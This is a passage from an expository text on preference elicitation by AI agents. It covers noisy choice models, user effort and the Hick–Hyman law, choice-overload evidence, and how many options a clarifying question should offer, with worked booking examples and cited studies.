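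Researchers also disagree about what makes a comparison difficult. In the plate example, the logit model implies that the best pair of speeds is the most extreme one, 0 or 10 m/s, with a gain of 0.76 bits. A user who wants 5.5 m/s might find that choice odd, since one robot never reaches the plate and the other is alarmingly fast. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people answer unreliably both when two items are nearly identical and when they are too different to have a common basis for comparison. In their choice model, the noise grows with the distance between each item and what the user wants, so the most informative pairs are a moderate distance apart. They tested their method on simulated preferences, a dataset of people's choices between text summaries, and a simulated robot. These tests do not directly measure what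 people find difficult, which they present as typical behaviour.

An agent can keep the logit model but learn each user's β instead of assuming it. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known goal, asked them questions about it, and found the β that best explained their answers. They show that overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. If a user never makes mistakes, her true preferences remain among the best explanations of her answers whatever β the agent assumes. If she does make a mistake, the probability of that answer under her true preferences shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose she picks the worse of two options, and the other is better by 3 units. With an assumed β of 1, the model makes her answer about 20 times less likely than the right one. With a β of 3, it is about 8,100 times less likely, so one mistake could convince the agent of the wrong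 intent.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise using a low estimate of β when its value is uncertain. But a low estimate has a drawback when the agent also chooses the questions. In one of their simulations, people were very reliable at comparisons and very unreliable at demonstrations. A robot that assumed the same intermediate β for both undervalued the comparisons and so learned less.

Learning β also helped with some simulated users who did not follow the logit model. It improved results for those who were short-sighted or who paid too much attention to the most intense moments, but not for those who were overly optimistic. Even where it helped, the fitted model often did much worse than one given the exact bias. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by having the controls slip. It made little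 difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Asking a user to pretend to have some other goal may be awkward, so an assistant could instead estimate β from her ordinary answers, while allowing for its uncertainty about what she wants.

Another approach is to let the user express doubt. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" option to their two-way questions, and extend the choice model with a number δ (delta) for the smallest difference in value that a user can perceive. When δ is zero, this becomes the ordinary logit model. When δ is 1, a user who sees two identical movements says "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each movement 27% of the time. If one movement is better by 3 units, she picks it 88% of the time, says "About Equal" 10% of the time and picks the worse one 2% of the time. Without the extra option, she would pick the worse one 5% of the time.

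In the simulations, the "About Equal" option reduced the average number of mistakes to between 1.1 and 1.7 with information gain and between 2.0 and 2.8 with volume removal, and the robots learned faster. Part of the improvement came from the "About Equal" answers, from which the robot could learn that the user valued the two movements similarly. When Bıyık and colleagues had the robot ignore these answers, it learned more slowly in three of the four environments. The option still helped when the robot did not know each user's δ. However, the simulated users followed the extended model, and the study with real people did not include the option, so it remains unclear how people would use it. The question would also be more complicated with longer lists, because the user would have to say which of the movements seemed equal.

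## What a question costs the user

Answering questions takes time, even for a user who answers them all correctly, and she may resent being asked. To weigh this burden against the value of the answer, the agent must estimate how large the burden is and how it changes as the list of options grows.

### The parts of the cost

Suppose the booking agent asks the traveller "Thursday or Friday?" If she still has the chat open, she can answer at once. If the question comes twenty minutes later, when she is in a meeting, she has to notice the message, stop what she is doing, remember the request and afterwards find her place again. Handling the interruption and reading the question itself take the same effort whether the agent offers two options or eight, so together they make up the fixed cost. The per-option cost is the effort of reading each additional option and, if she has no settled preference,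 comparing it with the others. An open question has no options to read, but she has to think of an answer and type it.

Waiting can hurt the user even when it takes no effort. If an agent booking travel stops work until the user replies, the fare may go up before she reads the question.

How much a question annoys the user depends more on what the agent asks than on how many answer options it offers. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023), a review of systems that help people find information through dialogue, discusses questions about age or gender. The answer may improve the results, but the user may not know why the system is asking, what will happen to her answer, or what follows if she declines. A web form can mark required fields with an asterisk, but spoken systems rarely have an equivalent. According to the review, someone using a search page can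 also ignore a question and go straight to the results, which may be impossible when the system only speaks.

Some users don't reply to clarifying questions. According to the same review, people who post a problem on question-and-answer websites such as Stack Exchange are very likely to answer when asked which of several things they mean, but less likely to answer when asked only for confirmation. A user who ignores a question has still had to read it, and the agent has learned little or nothing.

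The effort of answering a question is separate from the chance of answering it wrongly. Reading out a passport number digit by digit is tedious but will probably give the right answer, while tapping the first item in a list takes a second and may well give the wrong one. The agent's choice model already accounts for wrong answers, so penalizing them again in the user cost would count them twice. Of the consequences of a wrong answer, only the time the user spends correcting it belongs in the user cost.

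### How the cost grows with the list

The simplest assumption is that every question takes the same effort to answer. Alternatively, effort may grow linearly, with a fixed amount for the question plus an equal amount for each option. It may also grow logarithmically, so that each doubling of the number of options adds the same amount. If the user compares each option with every other, effort can grow with the number of pairs, which is k(k − 1)/2 for k options.

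The table shows how far these assumptions diverge. Each case starts with a fixed 2 seconds, then adds 0.2 seconds per doubling in the logarithmic case and half a second per option or per pair in the last two cases. The 0.2 comes from an experiment described below, and the other figures are for illustration.

| Growth | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
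| Logarithmic | 2.2 s | 2.4 s | 2.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Linear | 3.0 s | 4.0 s | 6.0 s | 10.0 s |
| Every pair | 2.5 s | 5.0 s | 16.0 s | 62.0 s |

Treating the user's effort as constant is a fair approximation when the interruption outweighs everything else, as it would for the traveller in her meeting. Logarithmic growth is plausible when the user knows what she wants and the list is in a familiar order. Someone looking for Madrid in an alphabetical list of cities can jump to the middle and ignore most of the other names.

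If the same cities were in random order, she would have to check them one by one. She could stop on reaching Madrid, after (k + 1)/2 lines on average, so her effort would still grow linearly, but half as fast as if she read the whole list. In the extreme case, a traveller choosing among eight unfamiliar hotels that differ in price, noise and location would compare all 28 pairs. Most people would presumably keep a favourite in mind and compare it with each new hotel, which takes only seven comparisons and grows linearly with the number of hotels.

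### The Hick–Hyman law

The best-known evidence for logarithmic growth comes from experiments on reaction time in the early 1950s. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) reviews these experiments and their use in human–computer interaction. The psychologist William Hick arranged ten lamps in an irregular circle and gave the participant a key for each finger. Every five seconds a lamp lit up, and the participant pressed the matching key. Hick varied the number of lamps in use from two to ten. He was the only participant in the first experiment, which he began after more than 8,000 practice trials.

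Ray Hyman then showed that the number of lamps was not what mattered. He made some lights more likely than others, or made the next light partly predictable from the last, and reaction times followed the entropy:

reaction time = a + b × H

Here H is the participant's uncertainty, in bits, about which signal will come, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the task. For k equally likely signals, Hick found that log₂(k + 1) fitted slightly better than log₂ k, and he attributed the extra 1 to uncertainty about whether any lamp would light. His experiments gave a slope b of about 0.2 seconds per bit.

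The bits in Hick's experiment measure a different uncertainty from the bits a clarifying agent gains. Hick's participant was unsure what the lamps would do, and the apparatus determined the right response. When a traveller chooses a seat, the agent is unsure what she wants, but she doesn't have to wait for a signal to find out. The agent's uncertainty, however great, does not in itself slow her down.

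The slope is also small. Going from two signals to eight adds 2 bits, and so 0.4 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read six more lines of text. Liu and colleagues report that the slope can be close to zero when the response follows naturally from the signal, as when people read numerals aloud or press a key that vibrates under their finger. Practice also reduces the slope, which in one study fell from 0.073 to 0.023 seconds per bit over two months. Liu and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments in which people selected a highlighted command on a screen, and found slopes between 0.004 and 0.032 seconds per bit. They conclude that reaction time is nearly constant in most interface tasks, and that when total time grows logarithmically, the cause is usually something else, such as searching an ordered menu.

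Hick's work also shows that people can reduce their effort by accepting more mistakes. In his second experiment, he and one other participant deliberately responded so fast that they made mistakes. The information their responses carried, after allowing for the mistakes, was still proportional to the time they took. But a later study by Paul Fitts found that once mistakes left more than 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the signal, hurrying lost information faster than it saved time. An agent that measures only how quickly its users reply could therefore take a careless answer as a sign that the question was easy.

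Liu and colleagues show that Hick's law favors one long menu over several short ones, although designers often cite it as a reason to divide long menus. If choice time followed the law, choosing from 32 cars on a single web page would take a + 5b, where a is a fixed time per choice and b is the time added each time the number of options doubles. Picking one of four categories and then one of eight cars would take 2a + 5b, because the user makes two choices. Splitting the cars across four pages in no particular order would take even longer, 2.5a + 7.5b, because the user would look through two and a half pages on average.

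If answering time grows linearly with the number of options, splitting a list can save time. By the table's figures, choosing from 32 cars on one page would take 18 seconds, while the two-stage choice would take 10. Liu and colleagues' recommendation to always split options that fall into categories is too strong for short lists. The booking agent's eight combinations of day and seat would take 6 seconds as one question, while asking about the day and then the seat would take 3 + 4 = 7 seconds. Two questions are quicker here only if the fixed time per question is less than the time it takes to read two options.

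### Do long lists put people off?

A long list might burden the user beyond the time it takes to read. The *choice overload* hypothesis is that people faced with many options become less willing to choose, or less satisfied with their choice. In the classic experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper displayed either 6 or 24 exotic jams on a tasting table in an upscale American grocery store. Of the customers who stopped at the small display, 30% bought a jam, compared with 3% at the large one.

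Scheibehenne (2008), in *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, tried to repeat the original jam experiment in Berlin as closely as he could. Over two Saturdays, his assistants gave discount coupons to 504 customers who came to a table with 6 or 24 jams, and switched the display every hour. Customers redeemed 33% of the coupons from the small display and 32% from the large one. A study of this size had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Customers redeemed 46% of the coupons on the day they were worth one euro and 24% on the day they were worth half that, so the measure could evidently detect differences in motivation. Two further replications, with wine and jelly beans, also found no choice overload.

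Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd's *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), a meta-analysis of 50 experiments with 5,036 participants, found that offering more options had virtually no effect on average. Results varied considerably between experiments, so the number of options may still matter in some cases. According to *Too many choices?* (2010), a press release about the work, the researchers could not identify conditions that would reliably produce choice overload. A later meta-analysis of 99 observations did find four factors that overload depends on: how complex the options are, how difficult the task is, how uncertain people are about their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve by choosing.

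More recent studies still disagree. In *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) gave more than 2,200 people £2.50 each, which they could donate to British charities. A longer list of charities improved both donation outcomes and the donors' experience, an effect the researchers call choice deprivation. But Long and colleagues (2024), who studied online shopping, warn retailers against recommending more products without testing how many work best. The UCLA Anderson Review's summary of that study adds that people who expect to regret a choice may put it off or abandon it.

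When an agent asks clarifying questions, overload is probably a risk with only some of them. A traveller who knows she likes an aisle seat can skip the other options and has little to regret. Someone choosing among eight unfamiliar hotels is unsure what she prefers and has difficult comparisons to make, which are two of the four factors. Unlike the shoppers, who could walk away from the jam and lose nothing, she needs the booking she asked for.

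### How often people answer questions in a search engine

The search engine Bing provides evidence on lists of about the length an agent would offer. For some searches, it displays a clarifying question above the results with two to five answers to click. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, analysed 74.6 million occasions on which it did so. They measured how often people clicked an answer, relative to the average for all questions:

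| Number of answers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative click rate | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Zamani and Mitra's team conclude that the number of answers is not a strong indicator of engagement. Questions with two answers did slightly worse, and the team suggests this is because two answers do not always cover everything a searcher might mean. Wording made far more difference, with click rates differing by as much as 500% between question templates. People clicked much more often on specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" than on general ones such as "What would you like to know about…?"

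Bing generated the answers for each search rather than randomly assigning lists of different lengths to the same search. A search with five answers may therefore have been more ambiguous than one with two, and its users more in need of help. If so, longer lists could put people off without the click rates showing it. Clicking is also an imperfect measure of effort, because anyone who found the question tiresome could scroll past it. The data do suggest that going from two short answers to five doesn't drive many people away, but they don't show what happens with eight or sixteen answers, or with answers that take a whole sentence.

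The same data show that an easy question can still get distorted answers. Bing had sometimes shown the same question with two neighbouring answers swapped, which let the researchers see whether position alone affected clicks. With two or three answers on screen, the same answer got more clicks when it was further to the left in 56% to 58% of comparisons, compared with about 50% if there were no bias. With five answers, the figure was between 48% and 54%. Answers with longer text also attracted more clicks. The researchers note that reading a few short phrases takes little effort, but these habits add errors that the agent's choice model would have to include.

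### Seconds and ratings

Researchers can compare kinds of question by assigning each an assumed amount of effort and then checking it against the time people take. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* for a system that helps people balance competing goals. They counted choosing between two items as one "interaction unit" and ranking k items as k units. Adjusting a slider to set a target or a strict limit counted as two units, one for deciding what to change and one for deciding how much.

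In one study, 21 online workers chose magazine cover images that balanced realism against vivid colour. Each worker tried several kinds of feedback and rated the mental effort on a five-point scale at the end.

| Feedback | Assumed units | Seconds per action | Time relative to a pair | Rated effort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 1 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.75 |
| Set a target or limit | 2 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
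| Rank all | k | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.25 |
| Pick some and rank them | k | 16.7 | 6.0 | 3.00 |

The assumed units put the first two kinds of feedback in the right order but gave the slider too few units. Ranking only some of the images took longer than ranking them all, probably because the workers first had to decide which ones to rank. Chen and colleagues convert the times into 3, 4 and 5 units, although the last time is closer to 6. The standard deviations of the ranking times were about as large as the averages, so a single figure per format hides large differences between people or tasks.

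Ranking all the images took the workers four times as long as choosing between two, yet they rated it as less effort. One possible reason is that the times are for a single action while the ratings are for the whole task. A choice between two images reveals little, so a worker may have had to make many of them. An agent that measured effort in seconds would treat the full ranking as the more demanding question, contrary to the workers' ratings.

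This study had no typed answers, but the slider resembles an open question in that the user has to supply a value, not just recognise one. The workers rated the slider as the most effort, though the version they used also suggested images they might have overlooked, which may have affected the rating. They also thought it expressed their preferences best, scoring it 4.25 out of 5 against 3.20 for choosing between two options. Kobalczyk and colleagues describe the same trade-off for open questions.

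A rough calculation shows how long open, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions take to answer. Suppose the traveller types 40 words a minute. A six-word reply such as "Thursday, aisle, near the front please" takes her 9 seconds, or 11 with the fixed 2 seconds for each question. On the linear figures used earlier, she could choose from the list of eight bookings in 6 seconds, and typing would be quicker only if the list had more than 18 options. Three yes-or-no questions that each halved the possibilities would take 9 seconds. If the agent instead proposed one booking after another, it would need 4.4 questions on average, or about 13 seconds. A single yes-or-no question is the quickest to answer, but the fixed 2 seconds for each one make a series slow. Typing compares better if the traveller mentions something that the agent would otherwise have to ask about later.

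### Turning effort into units of outcome

The easiest way to compare a user's time with a better outcome is to value the time at a wage. At $30 an hour, the 6 seconds it takes to choose among eight bookings are worth 5 cents. If the losses in the booking example are in dollars, this is trivial beside the $20 loss from a wrong date, and small even beside the $1 loss from a wrong seat. But a wage values every second equally, whether the traveller was idle or in the middle of difficult work, and it leaves out annoyance.

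The agent could ask her what she would pay to avoid being interrupted, much as Raiffa and Schlaifer's manager asks himself what he would pay to avoid an administrative nuisance. She might say she would pay a dollar not to have her evening interrupted. The question would then cost $1.05, or 21 times as much as the wage suggests. Her reply covers annoyance as well as time, but it is a guess about a hypothetical payment, and the agent has to ask an extra question to get it.

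A setting such as "ask me rarely", "sometimes" or "often" is less work for her. But the agent learns only which of the three levels she prefers, so the designer still has to decide what dollar cost each level stands for. The agent can refine that figure from experience. If she accepts questions that save her $2 on average but complains about those that save 50 cents, the cost of asking her probably lies between the two. That cost may also change from one hour to the next, while people seldom revisit their settings. Effort ratings are similarly hard to convert into money, since nobody knows how many cents separate a 2 from a 3, or whether the step from 3 to 4 is the same size.

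This conversion is the weakest step in the calculation. An agent can check its choice model against the answers people give, and its estimates of time against a clock, but it has no comparable way to measure what a second of someone's attention is worth to her. It can only check whether its decision depends on the exact figure. Chen and colleagues did a check of this kind by repeating two of their simulations with costs based on measured times, and their method still did better than the alternatives. In the booking example, asking about the date is worthwhile whether the question costs the traveller a few cents or a dollar, because a mistake would cost her $20. The seat question is worth a few cents but not a dollar, so the agent's decision there depends entirely on the value it assigns to her attention.

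## The best number of options

An agent that needs to ask several questions should get as much information as it can from the time the user spends on each one. The *information rate* measures this as the expected information gain divided by the user's effort, for example in bits per second. A longer list of options yields more bits but takes more seconds, and the best length depends on which of the two grows faster.

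The information rate doesn't account for the value of the bits, so the agent can't use it to decide whether to ask at all. It also matters less when the agent has little left to learn. The booking agent is missing only 3 bits, so a ninth option would add reading time but no information.

### Why three options can be best

Suppose the user spends the same time on every option and no time on anything else. A question with k equally likely options, answered without mistakes, yields log₂ k bits, so its information rate is proportional to

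log₂ k / k

The derivative of this expression is (1 − ln k) / (k² ln 2), which is zero when ln k = 1, so the peak is at k = e, or about 2.72. Among whole numbers, three options give the most information per option, at 0.528 bits, while two and four both give 0.500.

If a user is willing to read 24 options in total, the agent could ask her twelve questions with two options each, which allow 2¹², or 4,096, combinations of answers (12 bits). Eight questions with three options allow 6,561 combinations (12.7 bits), six questions with four options allow 4,096 (12 bits), and three questions with eight options allow only 512 (9 bits). Three options per question give the most bits, but less than 6% more than two or four, so an agent that offers two or four loses little.

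The psychologist Amos Tversky proved this in 1964. He assumed a fixed total number of alternatives, shared equally among the questions of a test, and showed that the test yields the most information with three per question. His proof does not show that three is best for a question asked on its own. If the user answers such a question perfectly, a longer list of options can only add information.

Computer engineers had reached the same number earlier while working out how many states a memory device should have. *Increasing returns and the efficient organization of information* (Mandler, 2020) reviews their argument and disputes the assumption that a device's cost is proportional to its number of states, k. A device with one state stores nothing and should cost nothing, so the paper makes the cost proportional to k − 1. Two states are then best, which fits the fact that computers store information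 in bits.

Mandler applies the same distinction to people. A user with the logical powers of Sherlock Holmes could reject all the options but one and deduce that the last is right without reading it. Her effort would be proportional to k − 1, so the agent should ask her questions with two options. Most people also have to read the last option, if only to learn how the questioner has divided up the possibilities. If a form asks whether a problem is "physical" or "psychological", the patient can't tell whether the third answer is "both" or "neither" without reading it. Their effort is proportional to k, so three options are best for them. Mandler calls it counterintuitive that less able reasoners should get more options.

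With some yes-or-no questions, people have to take in only one answer because they can infer the other. Anyone who reads "Are you allergic to penicillin?" knows what "no" would mean. Mandler notes that a medical form with 30 such questions can distinguish more than a billion types of patient, and that most people finish it in seconds.

### Adding a fixed cost

In practice, every question also has a fixed cost. If this cost is a, and each option adds b, the information rate is log₂ k / (a + bk). Setting its derivative to zero gives

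k(ln k − 1) = a / b

When a is zero, the solution is e, as before. The left side grows with k, so the best number of options increases with a, the fixed time per question. Once the agent has interrupted the user, it might as well learn more from the interruption. With the earlier figures of 2 seconds per question and half a second per option, a/b is 4 and the best whole number is six. If the interruption took a minute instead of 2 seconds, the best number would be 43.

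The title of Grier's 1976 extension of Tversky's result includes the phrase "with travel time considered". Travel time, which a person spends getting from one choice to the next, is a fixed overhead of this kind.

The next table gives the information rate, in bits per second, under the four assumptions about answering time from the discussion of the user's effort. All four start with 2 seconds per question.

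| Growth of time | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 6 options | 8 options | 16 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Logarithmic | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Linear | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Every pair | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

If the time to answer grows logarithmically with the number of options, as in the Hick–Hyman law, there is no best number. Each doubling of the list adds one bit and 0.2 seconds, so the information gained per second keeps rising towards a limit of 5 bits. If the user compares every pair of options, three options are best, even with the fixed time included.

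Under the linear assumption, any number of options from four to eight gives a rate within 4% of the best, so an agent that moderately misjudges a or b will still do well. Offering only two options loses more than a third of the best rate.

Users who make more errors on longer lists should get shorter ones. In the earlier logit example, where the right option was 3 units better than the others, the information gain was 1.24 bits with four options and 1.45 with eight. If response time grows linearly with the number of options, as before, this is 0.31 bits per second for four options and 0.24 for eight. The best number of options falls from six without errors to four with them.

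### What examiners found

Examiners have studied the number of options for decades, because test time is limited and shorter questions leave room for more questions. Coward and Lord (1950), in *Test Reliability as a Function of the Number of Choices Per Item*, studied how the number of options affects a test's reliability, meaning the correlation between two equivalent versions, to find the most efficient number. Lord (1976), in *Optimal Number of Choices Per Item*, compared two existing ways of finding the best number with two new ones.

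Budescu and Nevo (1985), in *Optimal Number of Options*, say that all such models assume testing time is proportional to both the number of questions and the number of options in each. To check this, they gave three tests in versions with two, three, four and five options, and recorded how many questions people attempted in the first 10 and 15 minutes and how long the whole test took. People worked more slowly when there were more options, but the times did not support strict proportionality. Grier's more general assumption fitted a test of mathematical reasoning, but only partly fitted tests of vocabulary and reading comprehension.

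Research on real tests mostly favours three options, although the formula above gives more when each question takes a fixed amount of time on top of reading the answers. By that formula, a student who needs a minute to solve a problem and 3 seconds to read each answer should get 13 options. Michael Rodriguez concluded in favour of three in a 2005 meta-analysis covering 80 years of studies. *Item statistics derived from three-option versions of multiple-choice questions* describes a typical case, in which human physiology students took exams that mixed questions with three, four and five options. Extra options made the questions slightly harder. One measure of how well a question separated strong students from weak ones improved a little, and another did not. The study concludes that going beyond three brings little advantage and takes up exam time.

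The wrong answers, which examiners call distractors, seem to explain this. A distractor that fools nobody takes time to read and adds no information. Alpine Testing, a company that develops exams, cites a recommendation to use three options when only two wrong answers are plausible, and to add more if they are plausible too. It also cites Rodriguez's finding that implausible extra options make little difference. Tversky also arrives at three, but his proof assumes that every option is equally useful, while examiners often stop at three because they can't think of a good fourth.

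*More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (Landrum, Cashin and Theis, 1993) found that psychology students scored better with three options than with four, even after a correction for guessing. It suggests that the shorter questions may have been more valid. But the two formats were used in different semesters, so the difference in scores may be due to differences between the students.

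### Why questions about preferences are different

A multiple-choice exam question has one right answer, and the examiner wants to know whether the student knows it. If the examiner records only "right" or "wrong", the result gives at most 1 bit of information, however many options there are. Extra options help only by making a lucky guess less likely. When an agent asks about a preference, any of the options might be right, and the agent learns something different from each possible choice.

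Suppose half of a class knows the answer to an exam question and the other half picks at random. The table compares how many bits of information the examiner gains with how many an agent gains when its user answers a preference question perfectly.

| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Preference question | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

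Going from three options to eight adds 0.26 bits for the examiner and 1.42 bits for the agent. If time is proportional to the number of options, two options are slightly better than three for this class, but three are slightly better if only a quarter of the students know the answer. *Advances in Item Design*, a survey of question formats, reports that Lord argued for two options, and notes that examiners can fit many more two-option questions into the same time.

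An agent that leaves out an option may leave out the one the user wants, whereas an examiner who drops a weak distractor loses almost nothing. *When More Alternatives Lead to Less Choice* analyses a similar problem for sellers whose customers need time or effort to evaluate each product. Customers may not bother to look if there are too few products, because they doubt that any will suit them, and finding a good match takes too much effort if there are too many. The number that makes a purchase most likely is finite when the seller spreads the products across the range of tastes. There is no finite best number when the products are scattered independently, because a short list then doesn't help customers search.

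Like a seller who can arrange the product range, a clarifying agent can choose how its options differ. Three clearly different hotels, one cheap, one quiet and one central, may serve a traveller better than eight picked without regard to their differences. For the same reason, evidence from exams is a poor guide to how many hotels to show her, but the principle that each option should be a plausible answer still applies.

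### An experiment that timed people

The formula for the best number of options needs real times, and Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured some. Their system learns to tell words with positive connotations, such as "healthy", from negative ones, such as "scary". It represents each word as a point in a space of 300 dimensions and looks for a boundary between the two classes. People can help by answering any of three kinds of question:

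- label a single word as positive or negative;
- select the most positive (or most negative) word from a list of k, and label it;
- rank k words from most to least positive, and mark where the positive ones end.

To estimate how long answers take, the researchers recruited people online and gave them lists of two to eight words. After they excluded participants who failed attention checks, they had data from 83 people for selection and 63 for ranking. Straight lines described the times best:

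selection time = 4.01 + 0.63k seconds

ranking time = −0.32 + 4.41k seconds

A straight line fitted selection times significantly better than a logarithmic curve, which is evidence against applying the Hick–Hyman law to lists that people have to read. But list length explained only 11% of the variation in selection times and 37% in ranking times. The rest came from differences between people, words and moments, which the formulas leave out.

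The researchers then ran the learning system with simulated annotators and counted the questions it needed to classify 75% of words correctly. Multiplying each format's count by its time per question gives the total time for that format.

| Format | Most bits per question | Seconds per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.37 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
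| Select from four and label | 3 | 6.53 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 6.9 | 17.32 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest questions, but selection takes slightly less time overall. The difference in time is so small that a modest error in either formula could reverse it. The paper also gives the number of rankings as 196 in one place, which would make the total for ranking 57 minutes. Both formats clearly beat labelling one word at a time.

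Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report a maximum of about 4.3 bits for ranking four words, which appears to be a slip. Their formula, log₂ (k + 1)!, gives log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits, the figure used here. Ordering four words can yield 4.6 bits, and placing the boundary in one of five positions another 2.3.

The figure of 4.37 seconds for a single label is uncertain because the experiment did not include lists of one word. It comes from setting k to 1 in both formulas and averaging the results. If people can label a lone word in 3 seconds, the total labelling time falls to 66 minutes and the advantage of the richer questions shrinks considerably.

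The learning runs used a simulated annotator instead of real people. For each word, it drew a score at random from a distribution based on people's ratings of that word, then answered according to the scores. This captures disagreement about words, but not the tiredness or carelessness that might set in after 191 rankings. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues note that their model leaves out fatigue. They found a similar pattern when simulated annotators judged the beauty of landscape photographs, with ranking again needing the fewest questions, but they did not time people on that task.

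### Three words or seven?

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also estimated the information rate for lists of different lengths. For selection, the rate was highest with three words. For ranking, it was still rising at ten words, the longest list they considered, although they had only timed people on lists of up to eight. By their formula, ranking ten words would take almost 44 seconds, which is a long time to spend on a single clarifying question.

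Selecting from ten words reduced the system's error more slowly over time than selecting from three, but it reduced the error more for the same number of questions. After 1,000 questions, the error with ten words was about 20% lower than with two.

For comparison with that result, the simple formula with a = 4.01 and b = 0.63 has a ratio a/b of 6.4, and the rate for log₂ k bits is highest at k = 6.9, or seven options in practice. This leaves out the label, which can add up to one more bit. With that full bit included, each question gives 1 + log₂ k bits and the best number drops to five, because even a short list then provides a good deal of information.

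The remaining difference, between five and three, arises because the simple formula overestimates the information gained by assuming equally likely answers and no mistakes. In the word task, when several words are about equally positive, the answer depends partly on chance, so a longer list adds less information than log₂ k suggests. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues find that the benefit of extra words shrinks fastest when scores are noisy. An agent that used the measured times and allowed for the label, but ignored noise, would therefore offer five words where three would be best.

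The best format also depends on the interface. With a different set of response times, the researchers found that selecting between two words gave the highest rate. They estimated a higher rate for ranking than for selection at every list length, yet with four words, selection took slightly less total time. A rate estimated from a few early questions therefore only roughly predicts the time needed to reach a given accuracy.

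### Rating scales

Instead of offering a list of alternatives, an agent can ask for a rating, such as how much the traveller minds a layover on a scale from 1 to 10. In that case, k is the number of points on the scale. *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* (2017) assumes that people have a true score between 1 and 100 but must report it on a coarser scale. Using all 100 points would be ideal in theory but is too demanding in practice. Among shorter scales, fewer points sometimes work better than more, and even two can be the best choice.

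For example, suppose two people's true scores for a hotel are 20 and 60, so the average is 40. On a two-point scale, where scores below 50 count as 0 and the rest as 100, they report 0 and 100, for an average of 50. On a three-point scale that divides the range into thirds and counts them as 0, 50 and 100, they report 0 and 50, for an average of 25. The two-point scale's average is closer to the true average because its rounding errors partly cancel.

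This is consistent with the rule that splitting options never loses information, because a three-point scale doesn't split the options of a two-point scale. Its middle third overlaps both halves. The averages also treat each report as an exact number, whereas an agent that applied Bayes' rule would treat "50" as a range of possible scores and be less easily misled. The result is a reason not to assume that ten points must beat five, but it isn't a reason to prefer short scales in general.

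### One long list or several short ones

An agent that needs to distinguish between eight bookings can list them all or narrow them down in stages. Mandler works out the best sequence of questions when effort depends only on the number of options read. With a single list, the user reads eight options. With three two-option questions, she reads six. If the agent splits the bookings into groups of three, three and two, and then asks which booking in the chosen group she wants, she reads 5.75 on average.

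He proves that, if the aim is to keep the average number of options read low, at most two questions on any path through the best sequence have a number of options other than three. If the aim is to limit the number read on the longest path, no question on that path should have more than five options. For instance, a three-option question followed by a two-option one distinguishes as many possibilities as a single six-option question, but the user reads only five options.

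However, Mandler doesn't count any fixed effort for each question, and including it can change the best number of options. By the linear figures, his two-stage sequence takes 6.9 seconds, compared with 6 for the single list of eight.

Some groups of options are also hard to describe. No short phrase covers a group of three bookings out of eight when the bookings differ in day, side and row. Mandler suspects that this is why real organisations' telephone menus depart from his predictions. Of the ten UK menus he examined, three minimised the longest path, and only one of those also minimised the average path. None of the ten offered more than six options at a time.

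Telephone menus are a good model for voice assistants because listeners can't skim either one. If an assistant takes 2 seconds to ask a question and 2 more to read out each option, the linear formula gives four as the best number of options. The same question on a screen could have six.

A series of short questions can also replace one overwhelming list. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (Liao, Lall and colleagues, 2025) considers databases of houses or cars with around 100 attributes, of which a buyer may care about three. To pick those three from a list, she would have to read all 100. The system instead shows her two items described by at most seven attributes, and she picks one or says that none of these attributes matters to her. Fifteen of these questions leave at most 21 attributes as candidates, and at most 17 more questions identify the three, provided she never makes a mistake.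 Each question has only three possible answers, but she may have to read fourteen values to choose one, so counting only the answers would understate her effort.

An agent can keep lists short and avoid repeated interruptions by putting several questions in one message. The traveller could choose a day from two options and a seat from four. She would then read six options instead of eight and spend the fixed time only once, which takes 5 seconds by the linear figures instead of 6. Three tick boxes, for Friday instead of Thursday, aisle instead of window and back instead of front, would take only 3.5 seconds if she reads each box as a plain yes-or-no question. The agent can't adapt later questions to earlier answers, but that doesn't matter here because it can't infer her seat preference from her choice of day. A greater risk is that she wants an aisle seat but overlooks the box, and the agent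 books her a window seat.

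## When information is worth having

The value of information is the expected worth of the agent's best action after the answer, minus the expected worth of its best action now. The worth after the answer is an average over the possible answers:

value of information = Σ P(answer) × (worth of the best action given that answer) − (worth of the best action now)

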